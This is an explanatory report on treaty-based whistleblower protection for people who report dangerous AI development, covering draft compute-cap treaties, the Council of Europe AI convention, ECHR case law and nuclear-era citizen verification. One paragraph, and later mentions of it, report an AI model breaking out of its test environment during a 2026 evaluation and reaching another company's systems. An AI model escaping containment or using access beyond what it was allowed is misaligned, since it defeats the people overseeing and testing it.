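# Whistleblower protection for reporting unlawful or dangerous AI development under international treaties

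## What would these treaty provisions do, and why were they proposed?

Whistleblower protection laws shield people from punishment for reporting wrongdoing or danger, usually something they learned about at work. Since 2023, private authors have drafted international treaties that would limit or halt the development of the most dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) and protect people who report violations. The more detailed drafts would prohibit employers from dismissing an engineer for revealing a secret AI project, and governments from jailing the engineer for it. No state has adopted any of these drafts, so nobody can rely on their protections today.

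### Whistleblower law and treaty law

Any whistleblower law has four parts. The first specifies who is protected. Some laws cover only employees, while others extend to contractors, officials or former staff. The second specifies what they can report. Many laws cover only breaches of law, but some also cover serious danger. A common test protects people whose reports are mistaken if they had a reasonable belief, meaning that someone in the same position could have believed the report was true. The third specifies the person or body that must receive the report, such as a regulator. The fourth provides a remedy for retaliation, which is any harm done to people because they reported. The remedy may be getting the old job back, lost wages or damages.

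A report is a protected disclosure if it meets the conditions on who makes it, what it contains and who receives it. A report that fails any of these conditions usually gets no protection, even if it is accurate. For example, if a country's law recognizes only regulators as recipients, a researcher who takes a true warning to a newspaper can lose their job and have no legal claim.

A treaty binds states, called State Parties or simply Parties, which make promises to one another. Employees normally gain rights they can enforce in court only after their own legislature passes a law to carry out those promises. Some constitutions let judges apply a treaty directly, but judges generally do so only where the wording is precise enough to decide a case. Unlike a national law, a treaty can create a recipient for reports outside the whistleblower's own country, and it gives other governments grounds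 to complain when one of them punishes a whistleblower.

### The two main drafts and their sibling

The earlier of the two main texts, from November 2023, is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (the Miotti draft). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offered it to governments as a template. Andrea Miotti wrote it while at Conjecture, a London AI company. The draft measures AI systems by the computation used to develop them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. States would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP outright, for both civilian and military purposes. They would also ban human-level AI and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human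 performance in most or all domains, regardless of the computation used.

Article VIII of the Miotti draft covers whistleblowers, along with an emergency hotline between national leaders and a duty on civilian developers to share evidence of danger and suspected violations. Each Party undertakes to establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers. A judge would find almost nothing in that phrase to apply, so the protection would depend on the law that each state then wrote. If a state wrote none, a dismissed engineer would have no claim. The draft's only dispute procedure is negotiation or other peaceful settlement between governments. There is also no international agency yet to receive reports, because the Parties only promise to negotiate one in good faith.

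Two years later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a much longer, full agreement with commentary. Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. This report calls their text the MIRI draft. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition. The Parties would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft would also restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. A new international organization, the Coalition Technical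 Body (CTB), would run the checks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

Both drafts put the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, though Miotti counts 32-bit operations and Scher and colleagues use a 16-bit standard. Either ceiling would outlaw work that large AI companies already do routinely, so their staff would be the most likely to report violations. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the agreement from May 2026, an estimated 30 or so models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first being GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the figures that Scher and colleagues cite. Miotti's ban also covers possession and use, so a company that kept running GPT-4 would be in breach, while the MIRI draft would allow current models to stay in service.

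*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book-site version") is closely related to the MIRI draft and appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same FLOP limits as the MIRI draft and much of the same wording, but different institutions. The MIRI draft's council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by unanimity. The book-site version has a fifteen-member council, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and an International Superintelligence Agency instead of the CTB.

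None of the proposals is presented as a finished treaty. The book-site version begins with "We are not policymakers" and adds that its writers are not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Why a treaty on computer chips needs people to talk

Most of the MIRI draft concerns hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which a few companies make and which inspectors can count. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues rate one H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. This makes a forbidden run on unmonitored chips impractically slow.

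By the same arithmetic, those 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin. Someone could therefore carry out a run of that size on hardware that inspectors are not required to monitor, and a colleague might be the only witness.

Research is even harder to observe from outside. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what once took nine times as much computation. A fixed ceiling on computation would gradually become less effective unless states also restricted the research, which satellites cannot detect. Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring it through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programs.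 They think this is feasible because so few people have the relevant skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. They also propose using whistleblowers to help find hidden chips, along with supply-chain records and monitoring of power consumption.

All of this assumes that insiders will speak, and the recent history of AI companies gives reasons for doubt.

### What has kept AI insiders quiet

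In the best-known case, OpenAI asked a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement in 2024. Such an agreement forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. Sayidali and colleagues judge that the law had offered little protection and that the outcome owed more to publicity.

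In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that broad secrecy terms in their contracts kept them from speaking up about the dangers they saw. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not illegal, a gap that changing the contracts would not close.

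During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. They write that it is unclear whether current American law would have protected that employee, because the warning would have concerned a danger but perhaps no illegal act.

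A treaty would narrow this gap by turning some dangers into violations. If states banned training above 10^24 FLOP, anyone who reported such a run would be reporting a breach of law. But a model could escape from a test without having exceeded any computing limit. This is presumably why the proposals cover more than violations. The Miotti draft, for instance, covers people who report "unlawful or dangerous" development.

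Motive is harder to document than contracts or gaps in the law, as a dispute from January 2026 illustrates. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy and had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the dismissal followed a leave of absence and that OpenAI's stated ground was sexual discrimination against a male employee. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, which included child safety.

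Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which side is right. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legislation, see this as the problem, because almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and the remaining employees conclude that speaking up is risky. That inference is reasonable within limits, but the case concerns sexual content in a chatbot, which is far from the catastrophes the treaty drafters have in mind. It is better evidence of how hard retaliation is to prove than of what AI insiders know and conceal.

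In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing a public statement with more than a thousand others is much safer than reporting one's own employer, but judging by the number of signatures, many insiders would probably welcome some international control.

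### Where international agreement stands in December 2026

Governments have not come close to a treaty of this kind. The most prominent recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is domestic. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The title is slightly misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and its text leaves open whether the commitments will later become law.

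*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and set up an independent committee of their own board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. Neither this article nor Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which draws on a White House statement, mentions whistleblowers or protection for staff who speak candidly to the auditors.

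The United States and China have held talks on AI but have so far put little in writing. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents, Rugaber and colleagues report. Their article doesn't mention individuals who might report through it. Within days, Trump played down further cooperation, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary announced an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November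 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that understanding.

MIRI never expected states to adopt its draft all at once, and it suggested a path in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips and research at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give notice of major training runs. The September channel resembles part of this second stage. Negotiations on verifiable limits would follow, and the whistleblower clauses belong to the agreement at the end.

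## Does any treaty in force already protect people who report unsafe AI development?

No treaty in force requires states to protect people specifically for reporting unsafe AI development. Until governments agree on something like the MIRI draft, an engineer who reports a danger has to rely on treaties with other purposes, such as fighting corruption or protecting free speech. The most useful is the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled in favor of several people who disclosed information from their work, including one who revealed tax arrangements that were legal.

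How much a treaty helps an engineer who reports unsafe AI development depends largely on its wording. If states "shall" protect someone, a government that does nothing breaches the treaty, but if they "shall consider" protection, a government can reject it after considering it and still comply. It matters just as much whether a dismissed engineer can bring a case, which only a few treaties allow, or has to hope that another government takes an interest.

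### The AI convention that lost its whistleblower article

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first international treaty meant to bind states on AI, and it covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius that September.

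Negotiators of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence came close to including whistleblower protection. In 2021 the committee that prepared for the talks recommended a specific provision on whistleblowers, according to Ævarsdóttir (2024) in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*. The July 2023 draft, *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2023), had no such provision in its chapter on implementation. Article 19 of the December draft, published as the basis for the final round of talks (Council of Europe, 2023), would have required each Party to take "appropriate measures to ensure protection of whistleblowers" in relation to AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The text was in square brackets, which usually means that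 negotiators have not yet agreed on it.

By March 2024 the article was gone. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, proposed restoring it in the same words, but governments adopted the convention in May without it. Her report gives no reason for the deletion, though in it she complains that states settled some of the final compromises, particularly on the convention's scope, in closed drafting sessions at the last moment.

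Losing the article weakened protection only modestly, because its wording was about as vague as the "appropriate protections" in the Miotti draft. Still, it began with "shall", so a state that provided nothing would have been in breach. All that remains is a sentence in the Explanatory Report, the commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside the treaty. That sentence describes "some form of protection from retaliation for internal whistleblowers" as "one option, in some cases". States are free to ignore this suggestion, and the commentary is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. It names no recipient for reports and refers readers to a non-binding 2014 recommendation on whistleblowers.

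Even with the article restored, most reports about dangerous training would have fallen outside the convention, because Article 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". A training run on an unreleased model is normally research of this kind. The exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and a lawyer might argue that testing the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 met that condition. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Ævarsdóttir wanted to narrow the security exemption and delete the one for defence, but the final text kept both.

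The convention's rules for private companies are looser still. Every Party must address the risks that companies create, but it can either apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union will rely on its AI Act. Ævarsdóttir's committee called this a "significant loophole", which seems fair because private companies build most of the leading systems.

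The convention does not bind anyone yet. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on May 15, 2026. The convention enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the ratifications are by member states of the Council of Europe. It therefore needs at least four more, and at least three of those must come from member states because the European Union is not one.

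### Treaties on corruption, dismissal and the environment

The UN Convention against Corruption has the widest membership of the treaties that mention reporting. It has been in force since 2005 and has more than 190 Parties, including the United States and China. Under Article 33, each Party "shall consider" protecting any person who reports corruption to the competent authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This includes contractors, customers and bystanders as well as employees. But the report must concern one of the offences in the convention, such as bribery, embezzlement or money laundering, and it must go to an authority rather than a newspaper.

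Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption would cover an engineer who reported that an AI company had bribed an inspector, but not one who reported only that the company was training a dangerous model. Even the report about the bribe might not be protected, because Article 33 only requires Parties to consider protecting people who report corruption, and a Party can do that without passing a law. The neighbouring article says Parties "shall take appropriate measures", within their means, to protect witnesses who testify about corruption, so the negotiators evidently knew how to write a stronger duty and chose not to do so in Article 33. Governments review one another's performance under the convention, but individuals cannot bring claims under it.

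Convention 158 of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, is stricter but covers only dismissal. Adopted in 1982, it requires employers to have a valid reason for dismissing a worker. Article 5(c) prohibits dismissing someone for filing a complaint or taking part in proceedings over an alleged breach of law by the employer, or for "recourse to competent administrative authorities". It therefore protects reports to courts and public authorities, but not to the press.

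The protection for complaints would not cover a report about a lawful training run, because the report would not allege a breach of law. The protection for recourse to authorities is more promising because it does not expressly require a breach. An engineer could argue that warning a regulator is enough, but a court could just as well find that the whole paragraph concerns violations. The convention also covers only dismissal, and states may exclude some workers, such as those on fixed-term contracts or probation. It would not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI and risked equity rather than a job.

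Where Convention 158 applies, states must let a dismissed worker appeal to an impartial body such as a court, which must be able to order adequate compensation if it cannot order reinstatement. France's highest civil court ruled in 2022 that the provision on compensation is precise enough for workers to invoke directly against private employers. But only about 35 states are bound by the convention, including France, Spain and Sweden. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and Germany have never ratified it.

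The Parties to the Aarhus Convention of 1998, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, guarantee the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Article 3(8) requires each Party to ensure that nobody is "penalized, persecuted or harassed in any way" for using these rights. This protection does not require an employment relationship. Who receives a request or complaint depends on the right being used, and may be, for example, the authority that holds the information or the court that hears the challenge.

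Article 3(8) would cover some AI disputes. If an engineer asked a planning authority about emissions from the gas turbines at a data centre and the employer retaliated, the state would have a duty to intervene. The article would probably not cover a warning that a model might help someone build a weapon or escape human control, because that is harder to describe as an environmental matter.

The Aarhus Convention's complaint procedure is more interesting for AI than its subject matter. In October 2021 the Parties created the post of Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders, and in June 2022 they elected the first, Michel Forst. People who face retaliation, or expect it soon, can complain directly to the Rapporteur, and others can complain for them. The Rapporteur can then contact the government, request protective measures, work through diplomatic channels or go public. The Rapporteur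 can't compel a government to act, but can respond within days, while the threat remains, whereas a court usually rules years after the damage.

### Free speech at work under the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees freedom of expression but does not mention whistleblowers. A state may restrict speech only by law, for a listed purpose such as national security or the protection of confidential information, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights bases its protection of whistleblowers on that last requirement. People who have lost in their national courts can apply to the Court directly, and its judgments bind the state concerned.

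The leading case is *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters because they suggested that a senior politician had put pressure on prosecutors, and the office dismissed him. The Court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears its most important cases, ruled that the dismissal had violated Article 10. The Court accepted that public employees who report wrongdoing deserve protection "in certain circumstances" and set out six criteria for weighing the public interest against the duty of loyalty to an employer (Yurttaguel, 2024).

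*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) extended Article 10 protection for whistleblowers beyond government offices. Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse at a care home in Berlin, complained repeatedly to management about staff shortages and then filed a criminal complaint against the company that ran it. Prosecutors dropped the case, the company dismissed her and the German courts sided with the company. The Strasbourg court held that Germany had failed to protect her freedom of expression. The ruling matters for AI because most laboratories are private companies. Article 10 does not bind a company directly, but a state can violate it by letting its courts uphold an unjustified dismissal.

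The third case is the closest to a dangerous but lawful training run. Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC. He gave a journalist 16 documents, mainly corporate tax returns, about the tax practices of multinational companies, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The country's appeal court reasoned that the damage to PwC outweighed the public interest, according to EU Law Analysis' *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023). A smaller panel in Strasbourg agreed in 2021. The Grand Chamber reversed that result in February 2023 by 12 votes to 5, the law firm DeBandt notes. The judges took the opportunity to "confirm, consolidate and refine" the criteria, in the words quoted by Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Halet v Luxembourg*. In their current form, the six are:

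1. The channel. Employees should normally raise the matter internally first, and turn to the public only if other routes are unavailable or would not work.
2. Authenticity. They must check the information as carefully as the circumstances allow.
3. Good faith. They must believe that the information is true and that the public should know it, and must not be acting for personal gain or out of a grudge.
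4. The public interest in the information.
5. The harm that the disclosure causes.
6. The severity of the punishment.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights added that judges should assess each criterion separately, without ranking the criteria or following a fixed order. It also declined to adopt a general definition of a whistleblower.

### How an engineer would fare

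Suppose an engineer works for a private AI laboratory in a European country whose national law does not protect whistleblowers. Internal tests suggest that a model in training could help an amateur make a biological weapon. No law forbids the training, and managers decide to continue it. The engineer sends the test results to a government AI safety body, and the laboratory fires the engineer.

The engineer is the kind of person the case law is meant to protect. Voorhoof notes that the protection is based on the working relationship, in which the employee depends economically on the employer and may suffer retaliation. An outside researcher who found the same danger would have to rely on ordinary free-speech principles instead.

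The engineer's choice of channel should cause little trouble, because the engineer told the managers first and then approached a public body, which is a smaller step than going to the press. *Halet* might justify even going to the press. The Grand Chamber reasoned that when the practices are lawful and part of the employer's normal business, internal reporting may achieve nothing, so an employee may report externally straight away and, where necessary, go to the media. Training models is an AI laboratory's normal business. A laboratory with a serious internal safety process would answer that it created the process for this sort of concern, and its answer would be stronger if it had evidence that managers act on such reports.

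The hardest question is how much public interest the Court would see in a disclosure about lawful conduct. It recognizes a public interest in disclosures about illegal acts, about legal but "reprehensible" conduct, and about matters that provoke public controversy over possible harm, but it has said that each category carries less weight than the one before. The engineer would therefore have a weaker case than someone reporting a crime, and would have to compensate by showing how grave the danger is. A credible risk of mass casualties ought to be enough, though the Court has never ruled on a risk of this kind.

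The laboratory might also argue that everyone already knows AI models can be dangerous. Luxembourg's government similarly argued, according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its submissions, that Halet's documents were "not fundamentally new" and merely illustrated long-known practices. The Grand Chamber rejected this argument because a public debate can continue for years and draw on fresh evidence.

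Authenticity depends on what the engineer reports. The test results are genuine, but the conclusion that the model is dangerous is a forecast that other experts may dispute. The Court does not withdraw protection merely because information turns out to be wrong, but it expects people to check it first. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), it ruled against a hospital doctor who had consulted only electronic records before accusing a superior of killing patients. The fuller paper files would have shown that the suspicion was unfounded. An engineer who repeated a rumour about another team's results would run the same risk, while one who passed on the actual results and kept them separate from predictions about the model's behaviour would be much safer. Good faith should not be a problem unless the laboratory could point to a grievance or a financial motive.

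Disclosures about AI differ most from disclosures of tax returns in the harm they can cause. In *Halet* the Grand Chamber widened the harm criterion from the employer's losses to all the damage a disclosure does, including damage to other people and to the public. If the engineer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its instructions for making a pathogen, the disclosure could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. A confidential report to a public body does far less damage. The last criterion, the severity of the penalty, favours the engineer, because dismissal is the heaviest penalty in employment law and frightens colleagues into silence. In Halet's case the Court found a violation even though the penalty was only a €1,000 fine.

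On balance, the engineer would have a good claim, but a weaker one after publishing sensitive technical material. Someone deciding whether to speak could not predict either outcome with enough confidence. Two panels of judges in the same court reached opposite results on Halet's 16 documents, and five Grand Chamber judges dissented. The EU Whistleblower Directive relies on fixed conditions rather than this kind of weighing, so people can at least estimate their position beforehand.

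Winning can also take many years. Halet handed over his documents in 2012 and won in 2023. Moldova gave Guja his job back after he won in 2008, then dismissed him again within weeks. He needed a second judgment, in 2018, to establish that this dismissal was also retaliation. The Court can find a violation and award money, but it leaves the state to carry out any other remedy.

Article 10 has a clear advantage over the AI convention because it applies to national security work. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013) the Court ruled for an intelligence officer who had exposed irregular telephone tapping by the secret service. A secret but lawful military AI project would be a harder case, because a government could argue that the work was legal and that revealing it helped an enemy.

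The Strasbourg system covers the 46 states of the Council of Europe. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters can use it, but employees in California or Beijing generally cannot. The nearest global equivalent is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also guarantees freedom of expression. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people cannot enforce its main articles directly in American courts, and it has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

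## Where did the idea of citizens reporting treaty violations come from?

The idea came from scientists and lawyers who wanted nuclear disarmament and doubted that inspectors alone could police it. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, described a version of it in a 1946 essay, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). By 1960, other writers had proposed most of what a whistleblower clause in a treaty needs, including an international recipient for reports, a ban on punishment and a promise of asylum. A complete draft treaty with such clauses followed in 1997, but governments left them out of the main weapons treaties they later adopted.

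### Inspection by the people

In the late 1950s, Lewis Bohn, who had written a RAND Corporation memorandum on the subject, and Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, independently proposed that ordinary people report their own governments' arms-control violations to an international authority. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, explains that these reports were meant to help detect weapons design and production. Instruments could detect weapons tests from far away, and by 1971 satellites could spot deployed missiles, but no realistic number of inspectors could search every building where a state might design or make weapons. That work requires many skilled people, any of whom might disclose it.

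Bohn proposed that the treaty oblige every government to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to hide a violation from the international authority, according to the passage that Rotblat (1993) quotes in *Societal Verification*. Governments would also have to publicize this law at home, and failing to do so would be a major violation. Bohn suggested telephone offices in each country so that people could report anonymously even if the police tapped the lines.

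Melman proposed guaranteeing the authority broadcasting time and newspaper space. The authority would also advertise in technical journals to teach engineers which machines, materials and tolerances might indicate a forbidden weapon. People could send reports by ordinary international mail. To check that the mail was safe, the authority would have test letters posted from all over a country, and would treat any letter that failed to arrive as evidence of cheating.

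The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn turned the idea into treaty language in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a revised UN Charter. Under their plan, anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a UN inspection service. No nation could penalize that person "directly, or indirectly", and the General Assembly would make rules on rewards and on asylum for informants and their families. In a 1961 work of fiction, Szilard went further and imagined a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved false.

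Portnoy identified four conditions for any such scheme. Enough people must be willing to report, they need a safe channel, they must learn of a violation and recognize it as one, and the authority must be able to tell true reports from false ones. He thought willingness would be the hardest to secure, and he had little faith in the usual inducements of rewards and asylum. He questioned how a reward would reach an informant under a hostile government, and how the informant would leave the country to claim asylum. He also doubted that Bohn's legal duty to report would work, because people who receive contradictory orders from their government tend to do nothing. He put more hope in persuading people that the treaty served their own interests.

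How many people would know of a violation depends on what the treaty bans. Portnoy reasoned that with more than a thousand missiles on each side, neither superpower could gain a decisive lead without many thousands of its citizens noticing. But "a small cabal" could break a total ban by assembling three or four warheads that fit in suitcases. The AI drafts cover both situations. A secret data center with tens of thousands of chips would have many potential witnesses, while a short training run on 16 chips might have one or none.

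In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors and report to an international agency. Khrushchev replied, "I am ready to undersign such a proposal at any time," but nothing came of it. Al-Sayed and colleagues attribute the idea's decline to American fears of spying and to the surveillance planes and satellites that states developed in secret and kept for themselves.

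### Rotblat and the problem of zero

In 1992 the physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the proposal under the name "societal verification". He had worked on the Manhattan Project and later co-founded Pugwash, a movement of scientists for disarmament. Rotblat accepted that technical methods were good enough to police deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, but he did not believe they could verify the elimination of the last few weapons. He wrote that verification that is 90 to 95 percent effective is generally acceptable for other kinds of weapons. In a world without nuclear weapons, however, the error would have to be close to zero, because a state that had hidden even a handful could blackmail everyone else.

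Later figures support him. *Securing our Survival* (Datan, Hill and colleagues, 2007) reports that the United States could not account for 2.8 tonnes of the plutonium from the first 50 years of its nuclear program. That is enough for at least 700 warheads, at the book's figure of three to four kilograms for a typical warhead. Most of the gap probably comes from poor measurement and record-keeping, but an inspector who found a discrepancy of that size could not rule out a hidden arsenal. Someone who had worked on such an arsenal could tell the inspector that it existed.

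Rotblat wanted the treaty itself to make reporting both a right and a civic duty, and to require each country to write this into its own law. Passing information to the international authority would then no longer be treason. He also proposed watchdog organizations of scientists and engineers, who would keep a register of specialists and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. Other warning signs would be a project that recruited more young scientists than its stated purpose needed, or large purchases of particular equipment. Such monitoring would suit AI research fairly well, because so few people have the relevant skills. Rotblat thought it could be done "without appearing to spy on one's colleagues", but that seems optimistic, since it would mean keeping files on people who had done nothing wrong.

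His argument explicitly assumes that most of the world has already agreed to abolish nuclear weapons and that the United Nations can enforce the agreement. The scheme was meant to help states keep a treaty they already wanted.

### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

A group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament specialists, coordinated by the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, drafted the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention (Datan, Ware and colleagues, *Security and Survival*, 1999). Costa Rica submitted it to the UN Secretary-General in 1997 as a discussion draft, and its drafters revised it in 2007. No state has adopted it. It would abolish nuclear weapons in phases over 15 years and create an international body, the Agency, to verify this.

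Article V of the 2007 text lists "Citizen and non-governmental reporting and protection" as a verification method, alongside inspections and satellite monitoring. Article VI requires each Party to pass laws giving "all necessary protection" to people who report violations. That wording is no more precise than the Miotti draft's, but Article VII spells out what the protection must include.

It begins with a duty. Everyone must report violations to the Agency, and this overrides any secrecy obligation in a national security law or an employment contract. An agreement like the one that OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo to sign could not have stopped such a report. The protections then vary with the recipient:

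| Paragraph of Article VII | Protection | Recipient of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | Full civil and political rights, and no loss of rights or privileges | None specified |
| 8 | No arrest, prosecution or trial for giving the information | The Agency or a National Authority |
| 9 | No discrimination by an employer, even against a job applicant | The Agency or a National Authority; opposing a suspected violation at work also counts |
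| 10 | Appeal to the Agency, whose decision is final, against a national decision | The Agency |
| 11 | Asylum in every other State Party for people in danger where they live | The Agency |

A National Authority is the office each government sets up to deal with the Agency. Someone who reported only to that office would be safe from prosecution on paper but would have no right to asylum under paragraph 11. This is a serious gap, because the government running the office may be the violator. Paragraph 11 is also narrower in that it covers a person "reporting a violation", while most of the protections cover people who report a "suspected violation". That may be a drafting slip, but a government could use it to refuse asylum to a whistleblower who was mistaken.

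Insiders have often taken part in the violation they report, and the draft makes that participation a crime. Paragraph 13 therefore allows the Agency to exempt people from punishment if they confess before it learns of the violation from someone else. The draft leaves some points open, in square brackets, including whether a whistleblower must act in good faith, whether the Agency must keep reports confidential and whether it may pay for information.

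The appeal to the Agency is probably the most valuable of these provisions for a whistleblower accused by their own state. Governments would also find it the hardest to accept, because an international body would make the final decision on, for example, a conviction for revealing military secrets.

### What governments adopted instead

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires these states to accept safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks on their nuclear material. The treaty has no provision on people who report violations. The IAEA's statute gives inspectors access to people who work with safeguarded material but does not protect them after the inspectors leave. Scher and colleagues also state that neither the NPT nor IAEA safeguards protect whistleblowers.

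The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much more intrusive inspections but no more protection for informants. Its inspectors may interview facility staff only with representatives of the inspected state present. Only a Party, not an individual, can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. A chemist who knew of a secret program would have to persuade a foreign government to act, which is the sort of contact that espionage laws punish. Each Party must make it a crime for people to do what the treaty forbids to states, but the convention does not protect people who report violations.

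Governments rejected the idea most clearly in 2017, when they negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Al-Sayed and colleagues report that the negotiators did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause", which would have provided for societal verification and protected those who took part. The negotiators left it out even though they wanted abolition and, since no nuclear-armed state attended, had no warheads of their own for a whistleblower to reveal.

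### Vanunu and Mirzayanov

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex, gave photographs and a description of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Before the newspaper published the story, Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country.

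Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist who worked for decades at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. In September 1992 he and a fellow chemist, Lev Fyodorov, revealed in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a new class of nerve agent, now known as Novichok, while Russia was promoting a global ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov in October and tried him in secret for disclosing state secrets. They dropped the case in March 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad, and he later emigrated to the United States.

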